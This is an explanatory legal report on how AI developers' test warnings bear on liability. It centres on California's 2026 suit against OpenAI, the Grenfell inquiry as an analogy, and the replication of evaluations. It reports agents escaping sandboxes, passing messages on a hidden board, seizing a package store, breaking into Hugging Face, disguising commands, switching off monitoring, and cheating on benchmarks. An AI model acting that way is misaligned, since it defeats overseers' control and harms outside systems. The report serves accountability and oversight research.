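A score below the threshold can still be a warning if scores are rising. Suppose the threshold on a hacking test is 60%, and three successive versions of a model score 31%, 44% and 56%. At that pace the next version will exceed the threshold, so a careful developer would test it early and have the safeguards ready. A single score of 56% would be much less informative.

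Some warnings appear in the logs but not in the score. For example, a model might open a file it shouldn't have been able to reach, or finish a three-hour task in a minute. An anomaly that nobody can explain is particularly serious, because the developer no longer knows whether its containment works or whether its scores are real.

A tester's written objection also counts as a warning, because it proves that whoever received it had notice of the problem, even if the tester was partly wrong. Specific objections are easier to act on than vague ones like "This feels rushed." For example, a manager who reads that a test machine has an open network connection can have it closed the same day.

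### Four responses to a warning

Sometimes nobody reads a warning in the test logs, because a long agent test can produce more text than any team could read. The claimant must then show that a careful developer would have searched the logs, perhaps with software built for the purpose. This is easier to show if the developer already owned such software and left it off during its riskiest tests.

In other cases, someone reads the warning but doesn't pass it to anyone with the power to act, which seldom protects the company. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a company as having notice of anything its agents have notice of and should, with ordinary care, have told it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, although other courts have been reluctant to do this in cases that require proof of intent.

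Directors can also be at fault for having no system for learning about problems. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received positive listeria tests for years, but the board never discussed them. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Such a claim requires bad faith, which is much harder to prove than negligence, and any money goes to the company rather than to its injured customers.

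A manager who sees a warning result and proceeds anyway has overridden it. If nobody recorded the reasons, the company must rely on its witnesses' memories, and a jury may suspect that the witnesses came up with the reasons after the accident. But a missing record doesn't prove carelessness, because an on-call engineer can make a sound decision without writing a memo.

A developer that overrides a warning and records its reasons may still meet its duty of care, because negligence law requires reasonable care, not correct predictions. Suppose a model opens a forbidden file during a test. An engineer traces this to one wrong permission, corrects it, repeats the test twenty times without a recurrence, and writes that any further occurrence should stop the run. If the model later escapes by an unrelated route, a court could still find that the engineer acted reasonably. It would probably find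 otherwise if the only recorded reason for overriding the warning was an upcoming launch date.

Even good reasons may not help under SB 53 if the developer's published framework promised a pause once a score crossed the threshold.

### Rebuilding the timeline

Lawyers can't classify a response until they know who learned of the warning, when, and what those people decided next. A log entry proves only when a computer recorded an event. To show when a person learned of it, lawyers need the alert ticket, the list of people who opened it and the messages that followed. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the first unexpected file from its agents to 20 April 2026, but the earliest staff observation it describes came more than a month later, around 26 May.

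Even the dates are easy to misread, because OpenAI's list of key events uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer. An event listed in the early hours of 6 July happened on the evening of 5 July for staff there.

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, about three-quarters of the participants who assessed a city's flood risk in advance decided that a precaution wasn't worth taking. Most of those who were told that a flood had followed judged the decision not to take it negligent, and an instruction to resist hindsight made no clear difference. Each side could ask an expert to assess a warning result without knowing what happened afterward, but the jurors will already know.

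Leaving harmless alarms out of the timeline creates a similar distortion. Suppose a monitoring tool raises 2,000 alerts in three months, and four of them involve a serious escape attempt. A timeline that listed only those four would make the staff look reckless, even though an engineer who opened an alert at random would have had only a 0.2% chance of finding a serious one.

An investigation can change the odds that an alert is serious. Suppose staff trace 23 of the alerts to agents working outside their assigned task, and three of those are serious, so a traced alert has a 13% chance of being serious. If a serious escape would cause a $1 million loss that stopping the test would prevent, the expected loss is about $130,000 for a traced alert and $2,000 for an unexamined one. If stopping costs $50,000, it is justified under Judge Hand's formula only for the traced alert. Both sides therefore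 need the complete set of alerts, including those that turned out to be harmless.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 was the first by a state over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also claims that in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. These are different faults, because OpenAI could ignore a sign only if someone had seen it but could miss one that sat unread in a log.

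One of the state's two claims is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. Records of warnings have helped prove such a claim before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. That paint was in many homes, however, and California will have to show that OpenAI's tests threaten the public in a comparable way.

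The state's other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about testing, let its agents enter other companies' systems without authorization, and broke its own internal policies. An unanswered alert could be important evidence for this claim even if it led to no damage, because OpenAI had allegedly assured the public that it watched these tests constantly.

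OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times helps California argue that the danger is continuing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But the higher figure doesn't show how many warnings OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack, because some of the incidents came later. The state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, which would have been early enough to serve as a warning if OpenAI knew about it at the time.

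To prove that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, the state would need more than the Critical label for Astra, which came after the attack and concerned a different model. It could argue that OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, without its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it must have considered that they might be able to attack real software. OpenAI could answer that it ran the test because it didn't know whether they could.

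### What the published reports show

OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings before the attack. Many agents shared an internal store from which OpenAI supplied the software packages they needed for their tasks. Agents began leaving notes for one another in the store and later used it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
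| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the store | They took the store offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
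| 8 to 13 July | No detection in OpenAI's account, though agents got back onto the internet and then broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones |

The May observation looks like a warning that somebody read but didn't pass on far enough. OpenAI states that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet responders had traced the June alert to that board about a week earlier. Under section 2332, the state could argue that the leaders' ignorance is no excuse, because other employees knew and should have told them.

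On the published facts, the June decision is the hardest to defend. The responders had found the source of the alert, but the run continued, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. If the on-call staff had reason to believe that the agents couldn't get beyond the research network, their advice may have been reasonable. It would look much worse if they knew, or could easily have found out, that a colleague had already seen agents on the internet in May.

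OpenAI responded to the July outage by repairing the store and reporting the flaw to the company that makes it, so the state could not accurately say that OpenAI ignored the outage. The state would have to argue that the response was inadequate and that OpenAI should have kept the tests stopped for longer than two days. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI can argue that no engineer could have patched that flaw in time. The state can reply that keeping the tests stopped, or cutting off the store altogether, would have prevented the escape without anyone knowing about the flaw.

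Other warnings were in records that nobody had reviewed closely enough. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of old runs and found that cheating had increased over the course of training the models involved. The more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents had also risen sharply during one of those training runs. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

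The unread log is useful evidence for the state, though it doesn't prove that earlier monitoring would have prevented the attack. Staff did receive an alert in June but let the run continue. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If any of those researchers had said so in writing before July, the state would also have a recorded objection.

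Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes more cautiously that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A company can accept that it could have acted sooner without admitting breach of duty, which requires that a careful company would have acted sooner.

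OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In six days at OpenAI, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and some 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

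The report by Wijk and colleagues is much better evidence of what the agents did than of what the staff knew. Its scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and the earlier incidents in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the official start at 26 June, which would include the June alert, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Neither report explains who made the June decision, or why.

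Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In these transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different logs. A lawyer relying on a particular command should check it against a second record, such as network traffic.

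California and OpenAI disagree about how the company discovered the attack. California understands OpenAI to claim that it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The messages between the two companies that week should settle most of the disagreement.

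One of the outside investigators wrote a personal post, "The Hugging Face attack surprised me," for the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI could cite this specialist's surprise as evidence that an attack on this scale was hard to foresee. But an outsider presumably hadn't seen the May and June alerts, and the legal test is what a careful person with OpenAI's information would have expected.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

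OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that California seemed to be targeting one company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That claim could help OpenAI show that its precautions were customary, but it could also hurt the company, because a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee. Much depends on when the other companies found the problem. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so those announcements can't prove what OpenAI should have known beforehand.

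Pusateri also pointed to stronger safeguards. Reuters reports that on 16 September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". These steps are mainly relevant to whether the danger is continuing, which matters because the state wants a court to control OpenAI's future testing. Besides the injunction, penalties and surrender of profits, California seeks an order to end the alleged nuisance and the return of any money or property OpenAI acquired through unfair competition.

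As evidence that the danger is continuing, the state cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. In its August report, OpenAI had said it was building a system to end an evaluation automatically if staff didn't answer an alert quickly. The state will want to know whether that system was ready by September and whether it covered training runs.

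Automatic alerts may not be enough either. The Associated Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That disclosure would make it harder for OpenAI to use a log with no alerts as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims by then. OpenAI's public statements mostly cover what it has done since July, but its formal answer in court will have to address May and June.

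### How much the other lawsuits rely on test records

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, about six weeks before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair practices and a public nuisance, based mainly on OpenAI's advertising and on harm to people who used ChatGPT. It cites some measurements, including a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. But outsiders carried out that study, and it measured unreliability, not dangerous capability.

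On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida cited the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents in its motion. Florida also argued that OpenAI's leaders had endorsed the idea themselves when they "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

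An executive's support for a law that would slow every company down is weak evidence of breach, because he can sincerely want that law without admitting that his own company has been careless. Records of how OpenAI handled warnings from particular development work would better support Florida's case for an order against that work.

Four nonprofit groups took a similar approach on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the year's incidents and then quotes the companies' executives. Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might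 not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements show that the companies knew AI could be dangerous in general. They don't identify a test result, the employee who saw it or the decision that followed. Amodei's 25% figure is about the whole future of AI, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how Anthropic's tests went.

| Lawsuit | Main evidence so far | Role of test records |
|---|---|---|
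| California | Incidents during testing, OpenAI's promises about testing, its disclosures to the public and the state | Large, but mostly through OpenAI's own summaries |
| Florida | Advertising, harm to ChatGPT users, incidents involving OpenAI's agents, executives' support for slowing down | Small |
| Nonprofits | Executives' statements, incidents at several companies | Small in the opening allegations |

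Unlike the two states, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, which California's Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging. The groups will probably rely on that decision, but each must still prove what it spent and why.

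California has the best chance of making its case about test records, which is why its subpoena dispute with OpenAI matters. If it obtains only more public reports, it can prove that warnings existed but may struggle to show who overrode them.

### What the Grenfell inquiry found about fire tests

A British public inquiry has made the kind of findings that California is seeking. On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in panels and insulation that burned. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examined years of test results, internal emails and testimony about those products.

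Arconic sold the panels, which had a plastic core between two thin sheets of aluminum. Builders could rivet them flat or fold them into hollow trays called cassettes. In French fire tests around the end of 2004, the riveted version did reasonably well, but the cassette burned so fiercely that the laboratory stopped the test. An Arconic witness told the inquiry that the company had treated this as a rogue result. That might have justified overriding the warning if Arconic had promptly repeated the test and found nothing wrong, but later tests confirmed the problem.

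Arconic did not give the cassette result to the British body that certified the panels, and the certificate made the product seem safer than it was. In a 2011 email, Arconic's technical manager acknowledged that cassettes behaved badly in a fire, but noted that the company could still work with countries with less strict rules. The inquiry concluded that from 2005 until after the fire, Arconic "deliberately concealed from the market the true extent of the danger" of the cassettes.

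Kingspan, which made a small part of Grenfell Tower's insulation, had a passing test from 2005 but then changed the product. The inquiry called 2007 and 2008 tests of systems using the new version "disastrous", but Kingspan kept relying on the 2005 result to sell the insulation until 2020. An AI developer would do something similar if it cited a reassuring score from an earlier version of a model after the current version had failed.

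Most of the insulation came from Celotex. After failing one test, the company passed a second in 2014 by adding fire-resistant boards at critical points. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, left the boards out of its report. The inquiry called Celotex's conduct a "dishonest scheme" and found that the laboratory had been complicit. Even customers who read the report closely couldn't have discovered that the boards were the reason for the pass.

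The government had also received a warning. In 2001, a large test it had commissioned showed panels with this kind of plastic core burning violently. Officials did not publish the result or tighten the rules.

The case against Arconic was strong because investigators could connect a specific result to the people who had read it, the certifier who hadn't received it and the sales that followed. California can't yet do that for the June alert. The alleged fault also differs. OpenAI disclosed its May and June warnings itself in August, six weeks after the attack, and nothing published so far suggests it used them to deceive a customer, as Arconic used its certificate. The state's complaint about the unreported incidents is closer to the Grenfell findings, but it is still an allegation.

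The inquiry took seven years and could legally compel evidence. But British law doesn't allow a public inquiry to decide civil or criminal liability, so its conclusions aren't a judgment against any of the companies. Arconic denies that it concealed information or sold an unsafe product.

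## Whether a regulator can repeat the test

After the Grenfell fire, the British government had a laboratory build test walls with the same kind of panels and set them alight. It didn't need the manufacturers' help, because sheets of the same panel burn in much the same way. A regulator that doubts an AI developer's result will find it harder to repeat the test. The developer usually has the only copies of the model, may have replaced the version it tested, and can truthfully say that the model seldom produces the same output twice, even from the same input.

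### Four ways to check a result

The table lists four checks a regulator could make, from weakest to strongest. The stronger checks can uncover more, but they depart further from the original test, so a different result is harder to blame on the developer.

| Check | Question it answers | What the regulator needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring saved transcripts | Did the testers score these runs correctly? | Complete transcripts, scoring rules, grading code, the same version of any AI grader | Missing runs, a grader that the developer has since updated |
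| Replication | Would the same test on the same model version give the same result? | The weights or access to a frozen version, plus the harness, prompts, sampling settings, target software, graders and computing budget | Retired versions, random outputs, changed safeguards, answers that have since leaked |
| A new test of the same capability | Does the result hold on other tasks? | Access to the model, new tasks, experts to check them, comparison scores | The new tasks are harder or easier, or measure a different skill |
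| Stronger elicitation | Could the model do more than the first test brought out? | Permission to fine-tune, better tools, a larger budget, more time | The testers teach the model a new skill |

All four checks also need staff with clearance to handle working exploits or biological instructions.

A regulator can re-score a test from its transcripts without access to the model, but the result can depend heavily on the scoring rule. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards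 those attempts and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A developer and a claimant could use the same genuine transcripts to support whichever figure suited their case, so a court should ask whether the testers chose their rule on cheating before they saw the scores.

Human review had already cut the estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, from about 13 hours to about 6, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

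Re-scoring is harder when an AI graded the original test, because the developer may have updated the grader since, and the new version can give the same transcript a different score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites evidence that AI graders recognize models from their own family and score them more favorably. A regulator that can't get the original grader could have human experts regrade a random sample of transcripts and check how often they agree with the recorded scores.

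California could similarly check OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face break-in. An expert could run the same version of the monitor over the saved July logs without running any agents. The expert would also need to know whether OpenAI adjusted the monitor after studying those logs, because a monitor built with that attack in mind would naturally detect it.

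Re-scoring can't reveal a run that the developer left out. A regulator should therefore compare the transcripts with a separate list of everything the developer ran, such as the records of the system that assigns jobs to the developer's computers.

### Why running the same test again is difficult

To repeat a test, a regulator needs the same version of the model, and the product name isn't enough to identify it. AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners. A lawyer who used the April result to describe what those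 partners had would be citing a test of a different version.

A regulator also needs the developer to keep the old version of the model running. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that stable access to a model, even after newer versions replace it, is important for independent replication. It also warns that a model can change so much in the 20 business days before release that outside testers end up with a different version from the one customers get.

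Models with downloadable weights largely avoid this problem, since anyone who saves the weights can run the same version years later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the developers' involvement.

Even with the right weights, a second run will usually take a different course. A model chooses each token partly at random, and the sampling settings control how random the choice is. At the lowest setting, small differences in how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations can still change a token. In an attack with thousands of commands, one early change may lead the model to a different machine on the network.

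Safeguards can also make a repeat test differ from the original. Cyber classifiers are separate programs, so a developer can update them without changing the model. A regulator that repeats an old test through the public service may find that the new classifiers block requests the old ones allowed, and wrongly conclude that the original score was too high. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, so a report has to state which version produced each result.

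Some tests also depend on what was on the internet the day they ran. OpenAI explains that AISI gave agents internet access in its cyber tests so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Websites change, and somebody may since have published the solution, which even a frozen model could look up. The regulator could cut off internet access for the second run, but that would change the test.

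Nobody could fully replicate the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A safe re-run would use a sealed network and an imitation of Hugging Face, whose defenses would differ from the real site's. The re-run could still help establish how often the agents try to leave their assigned environment.

### When outside testers change the test

A new test avoids leaked answers, but the regulator then has to show that it measures the same ability. Even two versions of one test can give different results, as happened with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. In its 2025 report on its o3 model, OpenAI used an easier version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares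 this with SecureBio's own results from a harder version that requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

A reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. SecureBio's results suggest that it was better, and that scores on the easier test had reached a ceiling that hid the improvement. OpenAI's figure is still accurate, because o3 did score 59% on the version OpenAI described. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly be called careless for not following it. Results from the harder test would be much more damaging to a developer that used the easier version after SecureBio had published its method, then cited the tied scores as proof that its new model posed no extra risk.

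A test with stronger elicitation is even less of a replication. If outside testers fine-tune a model and its score doubles, the first score may still be an accurate record of what the model did without fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends that if a model's performance was still improving when the budget ran out, the report should say so clearly and treat the score as a lower bound. A higher score later wouldn't contradict that result.

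### What ten attempts can show

A test run only a few times leaves a lot of uncertainty. In AISI's network simulation, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and the earlier version three times, but luck alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference as large as the one between three successes in ten runs of one version and six in ten of the other. If the two versions were equally capable, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs out of 20, and in 62,120 of them the split between the versions is at least as uneven as three and six. The probability of such a split, called the p-value, is therefore 62,120 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.37. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference. If the true success rates were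 30% and 60%, AISI would need nearly 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of getting a p-value that low.

At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten attempts are consistent with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with any rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap. GPT-5.5 also finished the attack in three of ten attempts, but that doesn't prove it was as capable as the first version of Mythos Preview.

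AISI calls the later version stronger and may well be right, because it has other evidence. That version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, the institute's second network simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But if the earlier version also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower and failed them all, the p-value for that comparison would still be about 0.21. An expert witness who claimed that the later version was better would therefore need more than the counts of finished attacks, such as the number of steps each version completed.

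The number of runs matters even more when a test is used to rule out a capability. If a model succeeds with probability *r* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails ten attempts in a row is (1 − *r*)^10. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 26%, so ten failures leave any success rate up to about 26% plausible. At a 26% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

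| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Those limits apply only to the harness and budget used in the test, and only if the test worked. If a broken command line caused every failure, 299 attempts would provide no more evidence than one. Running that many attempts also takes a lot of compute. Each run of AISI's simulation can use 100 million tokens, so 299 runs could use almost 30 billion.

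The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AI Security Institute researchers warned at the time that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the equipment. A developer that cited the failure as proof that the model couldn't attack power plants would have misread the result. The next version of the model completed the simulation.

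A failed replication doesn't necessarily contradict the original result. If a regulator repeated the original test on the first version of Mythos Preview and got no successes in ten attempts, Fisher's test, which accounts for the uncertainty in both results, would give a p-value of about 0.21, so the two results wouldn't clearly conflict. A defense lawyer might argue that the first result must have been wrong, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 30% would fail all ten attempts less than 3% of the time. But the 30% is itself an estimate from ten runs. If the regulator could run only five attempts, a model with a true rate of 30% would fail all of them about 17% of the time.

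A failed replication also can't disprove a verified success. Ten later failures would be good evidence that the model succeeds less often than the first test suggested, which may matter for calculating the risk but not for deciding whether the developer knew of the capability.

A regulator should also decide in advance how many runs to make. If it keeps going until the model succeeds, it can prove that the model has the capability but will tend to overestimate how often the model succeeds.

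### Who has the right to test a model

The European Union has the clearest legal power. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance with the Act if the documents it has obtained from the provider aren't enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, especially after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must consult the European AI Board first, and it can begin with a structured dialogue about the provider's own tests and safeguards. A provider that refuses access to the model risks a fine.

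The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, with at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for a long test. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. With this much access, the AI Office could attempt any of the four checks.

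A regulator can repeat a test only if the model still exists. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or later if its investigation restarts the limitation period. Developers replace models much faster than that, and the rules don't expressly require them to keep old versions. The ten-year rule in the Code of Practice covers only documents, so the AI Office could use them to re-score a test but not to run it again.

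The provider may have trouble checking the Commission's work as well. To protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, the Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. The provider would then have no record of its own to compare with the Commission's findings. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to respond, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted documents from the file. But the file excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the rules don't specify whether test transcripts count as internal. If they do, the provider might be unable to re-score a test that could lead to a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover.

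If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market after finding only an apparent violation. A test that nobody has repeated might be enough for that, even if it wouldn't justify a fine.

Britain's AISI has no comparable power and tests private models by agreement with their developers, as does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A developer can therefore limit what these institutes see and for how long. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's Code. A week is barely enough time to run existing tests, let alone repeat the ones that failed or build a better harness.

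Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Testers at the lowest level can only send the model prompts and read its answers. At the middle level, they can fine-tune the model and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which gives a more precise estimate from fewer runs. At the highest level, they can inspect the model's internal calculations. A regulator with only the lowest level of access can try to repeat the test but would struggle to check for hidden abilities.

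An agreement can also restrict what the testers publish. METR evaluated Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's report. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review, which it understood to cover only confidential information. However, it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A claimant can still use METR's findings, but the absence of a criticism from the report doesn't show that METR found nothing to criticize.

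A claimant might also be unable to get testimony from CAISI's staff, because federal departments can refuse to let their employees testify about official work.

In the United States, a regulator may get better access to a developer's model through a lawsuit than under a statute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't expressly let an attorney general run the model. But Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 lets one side ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information, and California's Code of Civil Procedure has a similar rule. Under the official notes to the federal rule, this isn't a routine right to enter the other side's computer systems. A judge might therefore have the developer run the test on its own machines, with settings both sides agreed to in advance, while the state's expert watches.

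Auditors under Illinois SB 315 won't start work until 2028, and their audits may not include repeating tests, since an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised by reading the records. Until then, the outsiders best placed to repeat a test may be the third-party evaluators that Anthropic committed to embedding in the company in Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. These evaluators could repeat a test while the original version was still running and the engineers who built the harness were nearby. But their access depends on the companies' promises unless a company writes the commitment into its safety framework, which would make it enforceable under SB 53.

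### What a report has to include

Outsiders who can't access the model have to judge a test from the developer's report. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 criteria for reporting tests that ask models chemical and biological questions. Under the standard, developers should identify the model version and the active safeguards, describe the elicitation, give the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score, and explain how they graded the answers. If an AI did the grading, the developer should name it and report whether anyone compared its scores with human experts' scores.

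STREAM also covers the developer's conclusions. The report should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before or after running the test. A developer that chose them afterwards could have set the limit just above the model's score, which a claimant would struggle to discover without the dates.

When details are too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. A court would then know where to send a subpoena. An assurance from the developer itself is much weaker, because it gives an outsider nothing to re-score. Charnock and colleagues mention, for example, that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

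Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met by at least one report, though often only partly. None of the reports described the elicitation fully enough, and none gave concrete conditions that would have disproved its conclusions about the model's capabilities. STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote these reports, so it would be unfair to treat the gaps as departures from an accepted standard, but a developer that left out the same details in 2026 would have less of an excuse.

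OpenAI made similar recommendations in May 2026. It wants outside testers to report the model, its reasoning setting, the tools, harness and safeguards, the number of attempts, the token budget, and how they checked for cheating, leaked answers and broken tasks. These recommendations are for third parties, but a claimant could reasonably ask why OpenAI's own reports should contain less.

STREAM measures only how fully a developer describes its work, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe a worthless test. McCaslin and colleagues also caution that even a very detailed report may not be enough to replicate the test if the model version, harness or questions are private.

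### Whether courts should exclude results that nobody can repeat

American courts don't generally require that the other side be able to repeat a test. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), police had measured the alcohol in drivers' breath without keeping samples for the drivers to have retested. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution didn't require the police to keep them. The machines were reliable enough that the samples would probably not have helped the drivers, and the drivers could still challenge a machine's calibration or question the officer who operated it.

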